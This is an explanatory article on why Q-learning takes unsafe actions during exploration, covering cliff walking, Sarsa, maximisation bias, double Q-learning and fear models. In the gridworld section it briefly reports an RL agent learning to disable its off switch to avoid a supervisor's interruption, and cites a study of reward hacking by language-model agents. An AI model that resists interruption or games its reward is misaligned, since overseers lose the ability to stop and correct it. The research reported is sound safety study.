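# Q-learning under safety constraints: unsafe exploration and how to limit it

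## How Q-learning works and why it must try actions

Q-learning is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to make decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical score for the results. Chris Watkins introduced it in his 1989 doctoral thesis. In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved that under certain conditions it finds the best way of acting. The program needs no model of its surroundings. It tries an action, observes what follows, and adjusts its numerical estimate of how good that action is in that situation.

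Q-learning creates a safety problem because it works without a model of its environment. The learner can discover that an action is harmful only by taking it or by using records from someone who did. This does no real damage in a video game, but a robot learning beside a staircase may fall and be destroyed. Researchers in safe exploration study how far such damage can be limited during learning.

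### The decision problem

Researchers model the learner's situation as a Markov decision process. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as a robot's position and speed. An action is a choice available to the learner in that state. After each action, the learner receives a reward, which is a single number, and moves to a next state. The reward and the next state may be random, but their probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on anything that happened earlier. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward that arrives k steps later is multiplied by γ to the power k. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is ten steps away counts for about 3.5 now.

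A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, either always the same action or one drawn with fixed probabilities. An optimal policy gives the highest expected sum of discounted rewards from every state. Q-learning looks for an optimal policy by learning Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the estimated total future reward of taking that action there and acting well afterwards. Once these estimates are right, the learner only has to pick the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

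### One update, with numbers

In its basic form the algorithm keeps a table with one entry for every pair of state and action. Suppose the learner takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then changes one entry:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · ( r + γ · max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) )

Each update moves the entry towards the bootstrap target, r + γ · max_b Q(s′, b), which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. Here, max_b Q(s′, b) is the largest Q-value among all actions b available in s′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves.

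Suppose a delivery robot rolls from a corridor onto a landing beside a staircase. The move takes a little time, so r = −1. The table's entry for this move is 4. For the landing, the table holds 8 for rolling onward, 5 for turning back and −50 for swerving towards the stairs. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the target is −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2, and the entry rises from 4 to 4 + 0.5 × (6.2 − 4) = 5.1.

Sarsa is the closest relative of Q-learning. Its name strings together the five items that it uses, namely state, action, reward, next state and next action:

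Sarsa: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · ( r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Here a′ is the action that the learner actually chooses in s′. The two rules differ only in that Q-learning uses the maximum where Sarsa uses Q(s′, a′). If the robot rolls onward from the landing, both rules give 5.1. If it swerves towards the stairs, the Sarsa target becomes −1 + 0.9 × (−50) = −46 and the entry for entering the landing drops to −21. Under Q-learning that entry still becomes 5.1. Q-learning records the fall only in the entry for swerving. This low value does not affect the corridor's entry, because the update uses only the highest value at the landing. In cliff walking, the standard classroom exercise on this point, Q-learning learns a path along the edge for the same reason.

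### Two policies at once

When a robot takes an action worth −50, it is usually because its designer programmed it to act at random now and then. A learner that always takes the action that looks best never finds out whether its low estimates of the others are wrong. The usual remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the learner takes the action with the highest Q-value on most steps and draws one at random from all the actions on a fraction ε of steps. With ε = 0.1 and three actions on the landing, the robot swerves on one visit in thirty. Averaged over these draws, the Sarsa target in the example is about 4.4, against 6.2 for Q-learning. The difference of 1.8 is the expected loss from exploring next to a staircase, which the Q-learning target leaves out.

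Q-learning involves two policies. The behaviour policy chooses the learner's actions during training, including exploratory ones. The target policy is the one whose value the learner estimates, and in Q-learning it is always the greedy policy, which takes the highest-valued action and never explores. Learning the value of one policy from actions chosen by another is called off-policy learning. Singh and colleagues describe off-policy updates as based on "hypothetical actions", meaning actions other than those executed. Sarsa is on-policy, so it learns the value of the behaviour policy itself, including its exploration.

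Because Q-learning is off-policy, it can learn from almost any data, including its own old experience, a human operator's recordings or the logs of a conventional controller. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, point out that methods which adjust a policy directly must usually reweight such data by probability ratios, which can vary wildly. Q-learning needs no reweighting because the maximum in its update refers to the greedy policy, regardless of who collected the data. Off-policy learning has a drawback when exploration itself does harm. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in *On-Policy Learning*, notes that ignoring what the agent actually does can be dangerous when there are large negative rewards, and offers on-policy learning as an alternative that takes the penalties of exploring into account.

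### What the guarantee requires

The proof by Watkins and Dayan covers a finite number of states and actions, bounded rewards, and a table with a separate entry for each state-action pair. The learning rates for each pair must shrink over time so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. A rate of 1/(k+1) at the k-th update of an entry meets both requirements. The infinite sum lets an entry move any distance from a bad starting value, and the finite sum of squares makes the noise die out. Every Q-value then converges to its correct value with probability 1, provided that every action is tried infinitely often in every state. Watkins and Dayan conceded that this last condition is strong, but added that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one when outcomes are random.

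Q-learning is guaranteed to converge only if the learner keeps trying every action in every state, including the harmful ones. Consider a state with four actions, one of them harmful, and a learner that already gives the harmful one a low value. If the learner picks an action at random with a fixed probability ε of 0.1, it still takes the harmful action on one visit in forty, or about 250 times in 10,000 visits. Most designers would let ε shrink. If ε equals 1/k on the k-th visit, the expected number of harmful choices falls to roughly 2.4 in the first 10,000 visits and 3.6 in the first million. These figures are per state, so a world with a thousand such states, each visited 10,000 times, would still produce about 2,400 harmful actions. The total also never levels off, because the learner would then try the action only a finite number of times and the condition for convergence would fail.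 An unrestricted learner that relies on its own experience therefore cannot have both the convergence guarantee and a limit on how many times it takes the harmful action.

The theorem allows two ways to avoid having the learner try a dangerous action in the real world. Its episodes "need not form a continuous sequence", so experience of the action may come from a simulator or an archive. The guarantee also applies to whatever set of actions the designer supplies. If the designer removes the swerve, Q-learning still converges to the best policy among the remaining actions. Both approaches require some prior knowledge of the danger, and many safe training methods differ mainly in what knowledge they require.

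The condition cannot hold at all when a mistake destroys the learner. A robot that wrecks itself the first time it falls down the stairs cannot fall again. The mathematics applies only if someone repairs the robot and carries it back upstairs as often as necessary.

### From tables to neural networks

A table is impractical when the state is a camera image or many radio measurements, because the learner will rarely meet the same state twice. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that takes in a state and outputs a Q-value for each action. *From Simulation to Reality* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement. The learner stores each transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer, and training draws batches from it. For each stored transition, training reduces the squared difference between the network's Q(s, a) and the target r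 + γ · max_b Q(s′, b). A second network, an older copy of the first that is updated only occasionally, supplies the Q-values in the target so that the target does not shift with every adjustment. Replay is possible because Q-learning is off-policy, so it can still use transitions collected under an earlier, much worse policy. The convergence proof does not carry over to deep Q-networks, and Watkins had already shown in his thesis that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly without a table.

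Soft actor-critic (SAC) extends the scheme to continuous actions, such as motor torques, where it is impossible to list every action and pick the one with the largest value. It trains a second kind of network, the actor, to propose actions to which the Q-function (the critic) assigns high values. In the version that *FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds on, the target includes the smaller of two Q-value estimates for an action drawn from the actor, which limits overestimation, plus a bonus for randomness that encourages exploration. Training moves the actor towards actions that maximise the Q-value, so SAC doesn't compute the maximum explicitly. Because the actor stays somewhat random, the SAC target partly accounts for the losses that exploration causes, unlike the plain Q-learning target. As before, the method uses a replay buffer and a bootstrap target, and it has to try actions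 to learn.

### Where these methods are in use

Off-policy methods matter most where new experience is hard to collect. Park (2025), in *RL without TD learning*, says researchers often have no other choice in robotics, dialogue systems and healthcare. In a study by You and colleagues, a deep Q-network on a working radio prototype chose how to encode each transmission in a mobile network, and throughput was 40% to 70% higher than with two existing methods when the receiver was moving. *Learning to Move Cities* (2026) lists traffic signals and network routing among the uses that have shown promise. For language models, according to the survey by Yang and colleagues, the default is a policy gradient without a learned value function, as in GRPO, which samples several answers to one prompt and scores each against the group's average. Sampling another answer takes little compute, while a critic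 would typically be a second full-sized model. The survey found only a limited number of attempts at Q-learning for language models and none in the style of SAC. Findings about unsafe Q-learning therefore apply directly to robots and network controllers, but only by analogy to chatbots.

Even in robotics, the family has a strong alternative in PPO, an on-policy method that discards its data after each round of learning. Kim and colleagues found their version of SAC about equal to PPO on simpler simulated robots and clearly better on complex ones such as humanoids and dexterous hands. But *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) reports a higher return for PPO (about 1,530) than for SAC (about 1,260) on one simulated humanoid, so the choice is far from settled. For safety, it matters more where the learning takes place. In *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026), SAC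 continued to explore and learn on the physical robot after training in simulation, and performance rose well above that of the simulator-trained policy.

### Safe while learning, safe when finished

Training safety concerns what the learner does while it is learning, and deployment safety concerns what the finished policy does in use. In Q-learning these involve different policies, because the behaviour policy chooses actions during training, while designers normally deploy the greedy target policy with exploration switched off. Evidence about the safety of one is therefore poor evidence about the safety of the other. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines the goal of the field as meeting safety constraints in both phases.

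*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which DrQ-v2, an off-policy learner that works from images, trained directly in a task where driving on grass was forbidden. It spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass before reaching top performance, and the finished policy still drove on grass at times. The alternatives in the study trained entirely inside a learned simulator, so they took no unsafe steps in the real environment during training. However, collecting the data to build that simulator may have involved unsafe steps. The comparison is also a little unfair to DrQ-v2, because its reward was not designed to minimise time on the grass.

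Whether violations during training matter depends on whether they can cause harm. Demirel, Wang and colleagues at Ericsson (2025), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Radio Access Networks*, train their network controllers in simulators because training on a live network is often impractical or too costly. Violations in the simulator harm nobody, so only the finished policy needs to be safe. *SPoRt* (2025), which presents a method for safely adapting an existing policy, reports that ordinary SAC committed several violations while producing the initial policy, and sets them aside because only the final version enters the results. This is reasonable in simulation, but on a physical robot those violations would be the main finding, and evaluating the finished policy would not reveal them. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) avoids this problem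 by plotting cumulative violations during training separately from the returns.

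## How the maximum in the update leads along the edge of danger

A running count of violations shows how much damage a learner has done, but it doesn't show why the accidents continue once the learner's Q-values are accurate. Cliff walking, an exercise devised by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, is small enough that the reason can be found by hand. The grid has four rows and twelve columns. The learner starts in the bottom-left corner and has to reach the bottom-right corner, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. It can move up, down, left or right, and each move gives a reward of −1. A move into the cliff instead gives a reward of −100 and puts the learner back at the start without ending the episode. There is no discounting (γ = 1), and the learner explores with ε = 0.1.

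The shortest way round takes 13 moves: one up, eleven along the edge and one down. Crossing one row higher takes 15.

### The arithmetic at one cell

If Q-learning has already found the correct Q-values, moving right from the first cell above the cliff is worth −11, because ten moves right and one down remain. Moving up or left wastes two moves, so each is worth −13. Moving down is worth −113, which is −100 for the fall and −13 for repeating the whole route. The maximum is −11, so the bootstrap target for entering this cell is −1 − 11 = −12.

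A learner with ε = 0.1 does not always move right, though. It does so with probability 0.925 (0.9 plus a quarter of the random draws) and takes each of the other three actions with probability 0.025. The average over the actions it really takes is

0.925 × (−11) + 0.05 × (−13) + 0.025 × (−113) = −13.65

The Q-learning target therefore leaves out 2.65 points at this cell, nearly all of them from falls. Over all ten such cells, the omitted falls total about 27 points, while crossing one row higher scores only 2 points less than the edge route. That total is a slight underestimate because it assumes the learner explores once and then acts perfectly.

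An attempt along the edge has eleven exposed steps, one in each cell above the cliff and one at the start, where a random move to the right also goes over. Ignoring detours, the learner gets through with probability 0.975^11, or about 0.76, so nearly one attempt in four ends in a fall. This gives about 0.32 falls per episode and an average score of about −47. The learning curves published with the exercise cover 500 episodes and agree well with this estimate. After an initial period, Q-learning scores roughly −50 per episode and Sarsa roughly −25. Q-learning does worse even though its table correctly values the edge route at −13 for a learner that never explores.

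Weatherwax (2005) repeated the exercise and obtained the same two routes. Sarsa kept as far from the cliff as the grid allows after ten thousand episodes, and Q-learning still walked along the edge after ten million. Sarsa's route is more cautious than the expected rewards justify. A fall from the middle row takes two random downward moves in succession, so the risk lowers the expected reward by about 0.7 points per crossing, while going up to the top row lowers it by another 2. One plausible reason for the extra caution is that Sarsa's estimates are noisy and a recent fall weighs heavily in them.

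### Is the maximum to blame?

A random draw by the behaviour policy causes every one of these falls. The maximum in the update sets the value of the cells where the draw takes place, but it doesn't select the action. The harm comes from valuing a policy that never explores while executing one that does. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, trace this observation to Sutton and Barto and to John's *When the Best Move Isn't Optimal* (1994).

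If this diagnosis is right, it should be possible to keep the maximum and still avoid the cliff. Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, do so in two ways. Their "expected" method mixes the maximum with the average over random actions, in the proportions in which the learner uses them:

target = r + γ · [ (1 − ε) · max_b Q(s′, b) + ε · mean_b Q(s′, b) ]

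At the first cell above the cliff the mean is −37.5, so the target for entering it becomes −1 + 0.9 × (−11) + 0.1 × (−37.5) = −14.65 instead of −12. Shani and colleagues also define L(s), the loss from taking one random action in state s and acting perfectly afterwards. Here L(s) is 37.5 − 11 = 26.5, and multiplying it by ε gives the difference of 2.65 between the two targets. L(s) is a useful measure of where exploration is dangerous because it is large in states where a single random action can do lasting damage.

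Their "surrogate" method keeps the update target the same but stores the action the learner chose before the random draw instead of the one it executed. If the learner chose to move right and the draw sent it down, the fall lowers the estimated value of moving right. The learner therefore treats exploration as randomness in the environment, like slippery ground, which ordinary Q-learning already takes into account.

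Shani and colleagues tested both methods on five Atari games in which one wrong action can end the episode, with ε = 0.01 in training. On River Raid, the surrogate method raised the average training score from 8,602 to 11,476 and the test score, measured with ε cut to 0.001, from 9,049 to 12,846. The expected method did less well, and its training score on Frostbite was 794, below the baseline's 1,191. These results support the diagnosis only indirectly because they are game scores, not counts of violations.

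Taking exploration into account can make the agent too cautious. In a variant of the cliff with a narrow passage in the middle, Shani and colleagues set the exploration rate at 30%. With that much randomness, the best policy is to stay on the near side, collecting tiny rewards, and never try for the goal. They got better results by lowering the rate to 10% in and around the passage, which requires knowing beforehand where the danger is. The same change did not help plain Q-learning.

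Which route is safe depends on the exploration rate. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* gives Q-values for a six-state grid. Going up from the start takes the agent past a wall, and it loses 100 points if it hits the wall. It can also go right.

| Method | Going up | Going right |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, any exploration rate | 23.28 | 19.48 |
| Sarsa, 10% exploration | 13.95 | 13.04 |
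| Sarsa, 20% exploration | 7.90 | 9.27 |

Sarsa's preferred action changes when ε rises from 10% to 20%, but Q-learning's stays the same. A designer who doubles ε to speed up Q-learning therefore doubles the danger of each pass without changing the route.

### Exploration at zero, shrinking, or switched off at the end

With ε = 0 the learner always takes the highest-valued action, so Sarsa's update uses the maximum value and is identical to Q-learning's, as Singh and colleagues point out. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, Jensen (2023) ran Q-learning on a version of the cliff where a fall ends the episode and reaching the goal gives a reward of 50. Averaged over ten simulations, the learner with ε = 0 settled on the best route, and those with ε = 0.1 and 0.2 scored worse because they kept falling.

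Zero exploration worked there because the grid has only one goal. In another of Jensen's grids, with a reward of 20 at one place and 50 at another, a learner that never explored was more likely to settle for the 20. A greedy learner also still has some falls. If the table for Sutton and Barto's grid starts with zeros, every action the learner has tried soon has a negative value, so an untried step over the edge, still at 0, looks best. To settle on the edge route, the learner must first fall at least once from each of the eleven exposed cells. Sarsa would have these falls too, because they happen before the learner knows where the danger is. With ε fixed at 0.1, Q-learning adds another eleven falls about every 34 episodes, even after it has finished learning.

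Singh and colleagues proved that Sarsa also converges to the optimal policy if ε shrinks at a suitable rate, for example as c/n on the n-th visit to a state, with c between 0 and 1. Sarsa's safety margin is therefore temporary, because Sarsa also moves down to the edge as ε approaches zero. Falls from the ten edge cells lose about 266 × ε points per crossing, while the longer route loses 2 points, so the edge route is better only once ε is below about 0.0075.

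Many schedules stop lowering ε before it reaches that level. In the blog post *A Cliffhanger*, ε falls from 1.0 to 0.01 over 2,000 episodes, and Q-learning ends up with a higher reward than Sarsa. At ε = 0.01, an attempt along the edge still ends in a fall about 2.7% of the time. The higher final reward does not count the falls in the early episodes, when the learner moved almost entirely at random.

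Once training ends and exploration is turned off, Q-learning does better than Sarsa. Its policy reaches the goal in 13 moves and never falls, while a Sarsa policy that crosses by the top row needs 17. Sarsa's extra distance protects against random actions that no longer happen. Q-learning keeps this advantage as long as the finished system moves as precisely as it did in training. If the ground was slippery during training, Q-learning has already accounted for it, because slipping is part of the environment and affects the next states used in the update. But it has not accounted for a gust of wind that first appears after deployment, which could push the agent over the edge.

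The lecture slides for the University of British Columbia course *Intelligent Systems (AI-2)* (2021) therefore recommend that the learner act at random all the time and use Q-learning before deployment. If it must learn on the job, they recommend using Sarsa and reducing ε gradually. Acting at random before deployment is good advice for a simulator but not for a physical robot, because a fall can wreck the robot as easily before deployment as after it.

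### Whisky, gold and water

A falling ε only helps if the designer controls it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a small world where the learner can change its own exploration rate. The learner loses 1 point with each move. Gold at the end of the route gives it 50 points, and a flask of whisky on the way gives it 5. Drinking the whisky raises its exploration rate from 20% of steps to 90%, so it then moves mostly at random while still losing a point per move. The state includes whether the learner has drunk, so nothing is hidden from it.

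A Q-learner treats the whisky as 5 free points because its target values the drunken state as if the learner would walk straight from there to the gold. When Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow, an extended deep Q-network, for a million steps with the Q-learning update, it drank the whisky. The same system with a Sarsa update learned to walk around the flask.

Rainbow had to be weakened to get this result. It normally uses multi-step targets, which add up several rewards actually received before bootstrapping. With three-step targets it quickly learned to leave the whisky alone, because those rewards reflected its own staggering. The gap between the two policies is therefore widest with the one-step target of textbook Q-learning, and may be smaller in a system with longer targets.

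Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to off-policy versus on-policy learning. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested this explanation with two versions of Sarsa on a smaller grid, over 15 training runs. "Empirical Sarsa" computes its target using the next action the agent actually takes, including random moves caused by the whisky, and it avoided the whisky. "Virtual Sarsa" instead draws the next action from the policy before the whisky modifies it. It drank the whisky, as Q-learning did, even though it is on-policy and its update contains no maximum.

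This result complements that of Shani and colleagues, who kept the maximum and removed the problem. Together the two studies are fairly strong evidence that the maximum is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of harm. The harm depends on whether the target describes the actions that the learner will actually execute. Langlois and Everitt add that Q-learning would also avoid the whisky if the designer treated the staggering as part of the environment and recorded the intended action, which is again the surrogate method.

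Ignoring changes to its actions is sometimes an advantage for a learner. In another of the 2017 worlds, a supervisor may interrupt the learner. Empirical Sarsa learned to disable its off switch there, while Q-learning did not.

Island navigation, also from the 2017 suite, shows how much harm remains when the behaviour and target policies agree. A robot has to reach a goal on an island without touching the water, which destroys it and ends the episode. At every step it receives its distance to the nearest water. Leike and colleagues trained Rainbow and A2C on this task, and both learned to reach the goal, but only after entering the water more than 100 times. Neither algorithm could use the distance reading as a constraint. Because A2C is on-policy, a mismatch between the two policies cannot explain its accidents. It had to enter the water to learn that water was bad, and a Sarsa-style update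 would not change that.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave text versions of the gridworlds to four language models, without training them on the task or telling them its rules. The models averaged between 43.7 and 46.0 points on island navigation and between 43.8 and 47.9 on whisky and gold. The estimated maximum is about 45 in both, though some of the scores exceed this rough figure. The models used neither a Q-table nor epsilon-greedy exploration, so their success is not evidence about Q-learning's update, but it fits the island result in that an agent with suitable prior knowledge, such as knowledge about water, need not learn from accidents. The models' knowledge was not reliable, however, as they averaged between −6.5 and −54.7, against a possible 40 or so, in a world with a lava lake whose position changes.

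### Finding the cause in a training log

Someone who finds violations in a training run needs to know which of these mechanisms caused them, because the remedies differ. The designer can easily collect the evidence by setting up the system to log the state, the Q-values, the current ε, the executed action and any violation at each step. A step is exploratory if the executed action differs from the highest-valued one. A random draw that picks the highest-valued action counts as greedy, because the greedy choice would have been the same.

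The first comparison is between the violation rates on exploratory and greedy steps. Raw counts would be misleading because greedy steps are far more numerous. When a Q-learner with a correct Q-table moves along the edge of the cliff, one in three of its exploratory steps leads to a fall, while none of its greedy steps do.

A high violation rate on exploratory steps identifies only what triggered the accidents, since the greedy steps had already taken the learner to the edge. It therefore helps to measure exposure too, which is the share of steps taken in states where one available action leads straight to a violation. The edge route has 11 exposed steps out of 13, while the route along the top row has 1 out of 17, at the start. In a simulator, the designer can measure exposure by trying every action from a saved state. On a physical machine, the designer may have to use distance to the hazard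 instead.

The next test is to rerun the training with the same ε schedule, learning rate and random seeds, but with a target that includes exploration. Sarsa is suitable, though its target is noisy. For a move into the first cell above the cliff, the target is −12 on most visits and −114 on about one in forty. Expected Sarsa averages over all possible next actions, weighted by their probabilities, instead of sampling one, so its target is −14.65 every time if the table is the same. In *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Expected Sarsa*, van Seijen, van Hasselt and colleagues showed that this lowers the variance of the updates and allows higher learning rates, up to 1 in a deterministic world. A difference between the two runs should then show up sooner.

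Expected Sarsa also suits deep Q-networks better than Sarsa does. Sarsa uses the next action stored in the replay buffer, which may come from a much older policy, whereas Expected Sarsa averages over actions using the current policy's probabilities. These must be the probabilities with which the actions are executed. If another component changes the learner's choices, averaging over the intended actions has the same flaw as Virtual Sarsa.

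Finally, the designer should freeze the Q-values from the original run and test them with exploration switched off. The combined results point to different causes:

| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Violations occur mostly on exploratory steps and drop sharply under Expected Sarsa | The Q-values ignored exploration |
| Violations occur mostly on exploratory steps and Expected Sarsa changes little | No safer route exists, or the reward charges too little for a violation |
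| Greedy steps cause violations early in training and then stop | The learner did not yet know the danger |
| Greedy steps keep causing violations, even with exploration off | The reward favours the violation, or the Q-values are wrong |

In a system with momentum, the action that causes a violation may come well before it. If a vehicle accelerates at random, then brakes but still leaves the road three steps later, the log will record the violation on a greedy step. The log should therefore also mark violations that follow an exploratory step within the system's reaction time. The rerun is also a training run and will produce violations of its own, so it should be done in a simulator if one exists.

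Violations that persist on greedy steps need the closest look. Weatherwax noticed that the Q-learning policy looked strange in cells the learner seldom visited, and considered this harmless because it seldom went there. That is true on a grid, but a robot pushed into such a state by one random action will choose its next move using the poor estimates for that state.

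## How estimation errors make dangerous actions look good

A greedy Q-learner takes the action with the highest estimated value, and an estimate that is too high by chance is more likely to be the highest. The actions it takes are therefore overrated more often than underrated, which makes errors in the Q-table more harmful. The learner can choose a dangerous action even with exploration switched off, and this is more likely when there are more risky actions to choose from.

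### Maximisation bias

Suppose a state has one safe action, worth exactly 0, and ten risky actions, each truly worth −1. The learner knows the safe action's value, but its estimates for the risky actions contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. But the largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.54, so the largest of the ten estimates averages about −1 + 1.54 = 0.54, which is higher than the safe action's value. Each estimate has a 0.841 probability of staying below 0, so the chance that at least one risky action looks better than the safe one is 1 − 0.841^10, or about 82%.

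This upward error, called maximisation bias, arises whenever a learner uses the largest of several noisy estimates to estimate the largest true value. With two risky actions instead of ten, the largest estimate averages −0.44, and with a hundred it averages +1.51. More data reduces the bias slowly. Four times as many samples halve the standard error and lower the average for ten actions to −0.23, but there is still a 21% chance that at least one of them looks better than the safe action.

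Q-learning then passes the error on, because the same maximum appears in the bootstrap target. If one action in a state looks too good, every action leading to that state starts to look too good. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) shows how large the error can get, using a simulated roulette player. The player could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or stop playing for a reward of $0. After 100,000 rounds of updates to every action, Q-learning with the standard 1/n learning rate valued each bet at more than $22. The discount factor was 0.95, so an error that recurs in every target can grow to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 times its size. An error of about $1.20 per target would be enough to keep the values at that level.

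Sutton and Barto use a smaller example to show the effect on behaviour. Each episode starts in state A, where going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left leads to state B, also with a reward of 0. B has many actions, and each ends the episode with a random reward of mean −0.1 and variance 1. Going left is therefore always a mistake. With ε = 0.1 and two actions in A, a learner with accurate estimates would still go left on 5% of episodes. Q-learning at first goes left far more often than right, and even in the long run it goes left about 5% more often than is optimal. This error persists because the learning rate stays at 0.1, which keeps the estimate for a regularly tried action fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.23. That is more than twice the 0.1 difference in expected reward between going left and going right.

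### Double Q-learning

The bias comes from using the same noise twice, once to pick the best-looking action and again to value it. Van Hasselt's remedy keeps two tables, Q_A and Q_B, and updates only one of them after each step, for instance by tossing a coin. If the coin picks table A, the update is

Q_A(s, a) ← Q_A(s, a) + α · ( r + γ · Q_B(s′, a*) − Q_A(s, a) )

where a* is the action with the highest value in s′ according to Q_A. For table B the roles are reversed. Since the tables learn from different samples, a lucky error that puts a* at the top of table A is usually absent from table B. With the ten risky actions alone, table B's value for the selected action averages −1, which is correct.

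In the two-state example, this change removes nearly all of the harm. In roulette, the estimates approach their true values much faster. Van Hasselt also tried a small grid world in which each step gives −12 or +10 at random. Double Q-learning earned clearly better rewards there than Q-learning, but after 10,000 steps its estimate for the starting state was hardly more accurate, so a better policy doesn't guarantee accurate values.

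Double Q-learning can also underestimate a state's value. With the safe action back beside the ten risky ones, the state's true value is 0. Splitting the same experience between two tables raises the standard error in each to about 1.4, and table A then selects a risky action 94% of the time. The double estimate of the state averages −0.94, whereas the ordinary maximum averages about +0.59. Underestimating is usually preferable near a hazard because it discourages the learner from entering, but it can also turn the learner away from a passage that is safe if taken correctly.

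Double Q-learning makes the state with ten risky actions less attractive to enter, but it doesn't make the learner less likely to choose a risky action once there. Van Hasselt's learner acts on the average of its two tables, and averaging brings the standard error back to 1. It therefore still prefers one of the risky actions to the safe one with 82% probability.

The remedy is even less effective with neural networks. Double DQN, the version for deep Q-networks, selects the action with the current network and values it with the older copy that already supplies the targets. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that estimation error remains and the result still depends on the quality of the targets. The two networks share most of their training history, so they also share many of their errors. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*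 (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about actor-critic methods, where the policy changes so slowly that the current and older values stay close together. SAC and related methods therefore take the smaller of two estimates instead.

### Paying for the correction

A learner that acts on its own estimates corrects those that are too high by taking the overrated action, getting a poor result and lowering the estimate. Van Hasselt points out that epsilon-greedy exploration helps Q-learning this way, because the learner selects overrated actions more often than realistically valued ones. In a game, the learner loses a few points with each correction, but when the overrated action is dangerous, each correction may involve violating a safety constraint.

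Suppose a risky action has an estimate of +0.54, every attempt returns exactly −1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The learner must take the action five times before the estimate drops below 0. On average, 1.6 of the ten risky actions start with a higher estimate than the safe one, and the learner must correct each one separately. Only exploration can correct an estimate that is too low.

Rare disasters make matters worse. An action that gives +1 with 99% probability and −199 otherwise again has a true value of −1. A learner that has tried it 50 times has about a 60% chance of having seen only +1. If the learner has tried ten such actions 50 times each, at least one has almost certainly returned only +1. More attempts without a disaster leave the estimate at +1, so only a disaster can correct it. The standard error of 50 identical results is zero, which makes the estimate look more reliable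 than it is.

### Starting values and unseen states

An untried action's Q-value is whatever starting value the designer chose. On the cliff grid, even a starting value of zero made every untried step over the edge look attractive. Some designers deliberately set the starting values high so that even a greedy learner tries everything. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with ten actions whose true values centre on 0 and whose estimates all start at +5. The method works well when mistakes are harmless. But if a harmful action returns −1 every time and the learning rate is 0.1, a learner that starts at +5 takes it 18 times before it looks worse than a safe action known to be worth 0, compared with once if it starts at zero.

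Van Hasselt separates this kind of optimism from maximisation bias. Optimism about an action wears off as the learner tries it. In roulette, the starting value of 0 was slightly optimistic, but Q-learning still valued the bets at almost $10 after 100,000 trials, even with a learning rate chosen to speed up convergence. Low starting values would remove the optimism but not the bias, and they would stop a greedy learner from discovering safe actions it has not tried.

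With a neural network, the designer can no longer set each starting value separately. The network uses patterns in its training data to compute a value for every state and action, even those far from anything the learner has experienced. Suppose a walking robot has earned 10 at 1 metre per second, 15 at 1.5 and 20 at 2. A network that fits this trend predicts about 30 at 3 metres per second, even if the robot topples at 2.5. Taking the maximum over speeds then selects 3, because the robot has no data at that speed to correct the prediction.

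*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2016) describes a robot barber with the same problem. Its reward rises steadily as the shave gets closer, until the blade cuts the customer. Rewards follow the same pattern in many physical tasks, such as when a robot drives faster or carries more. In these tasks, extrapolating smoothly from safe actions overestimates the value of dangerous ones.

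### Forgetting rare disasters

A learner with a table of values keeps what it has learned about a disaster, because each entry changes only when the learner takes the same action in the same state again. A deep Q-network uses one set of weights for all states, so any update can alter its values for other states. Replaying old transitions counteracts this as long as they include the disasters. If the replay buffer holds the latest 100,000 transitions, a learner that has not fallen for 100,000 steps has no falls left to train on. Lipton and colleagues argued that the network's values then stop discouraging the behaviour and the learner eventually repeats the mistake. Keeping every transition only slows this forgetting, because disasters make up an ever smaller share of the data.

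Adventure Seeker is a small test in which a player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and steps left or right by about 0.01, with some noise. The reward at each step equals the position, so standing higher is better, but going past either end is fatal. A deep Q-network quickly learned to keep the player on the hill. With further training, it collapsed into always moving right, and the player kept dying periodically. On Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the network settled into a constant failure rate.

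Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the "fear model", that predicts the probability of a disaster within the next few steps. Half of each training batch comes from a store of states that shortly preceded a disaster, and half from a store of safe states. They subtract an amount proportional to the predicted probability from the Q-learning target. On Adventure Seeker, every learner with a fear model stopped dying within 14 runs. But on Cart-Pole, when the fear model looked only about five steps ahead, some runs still failed often because the warning came too late to save the pole.

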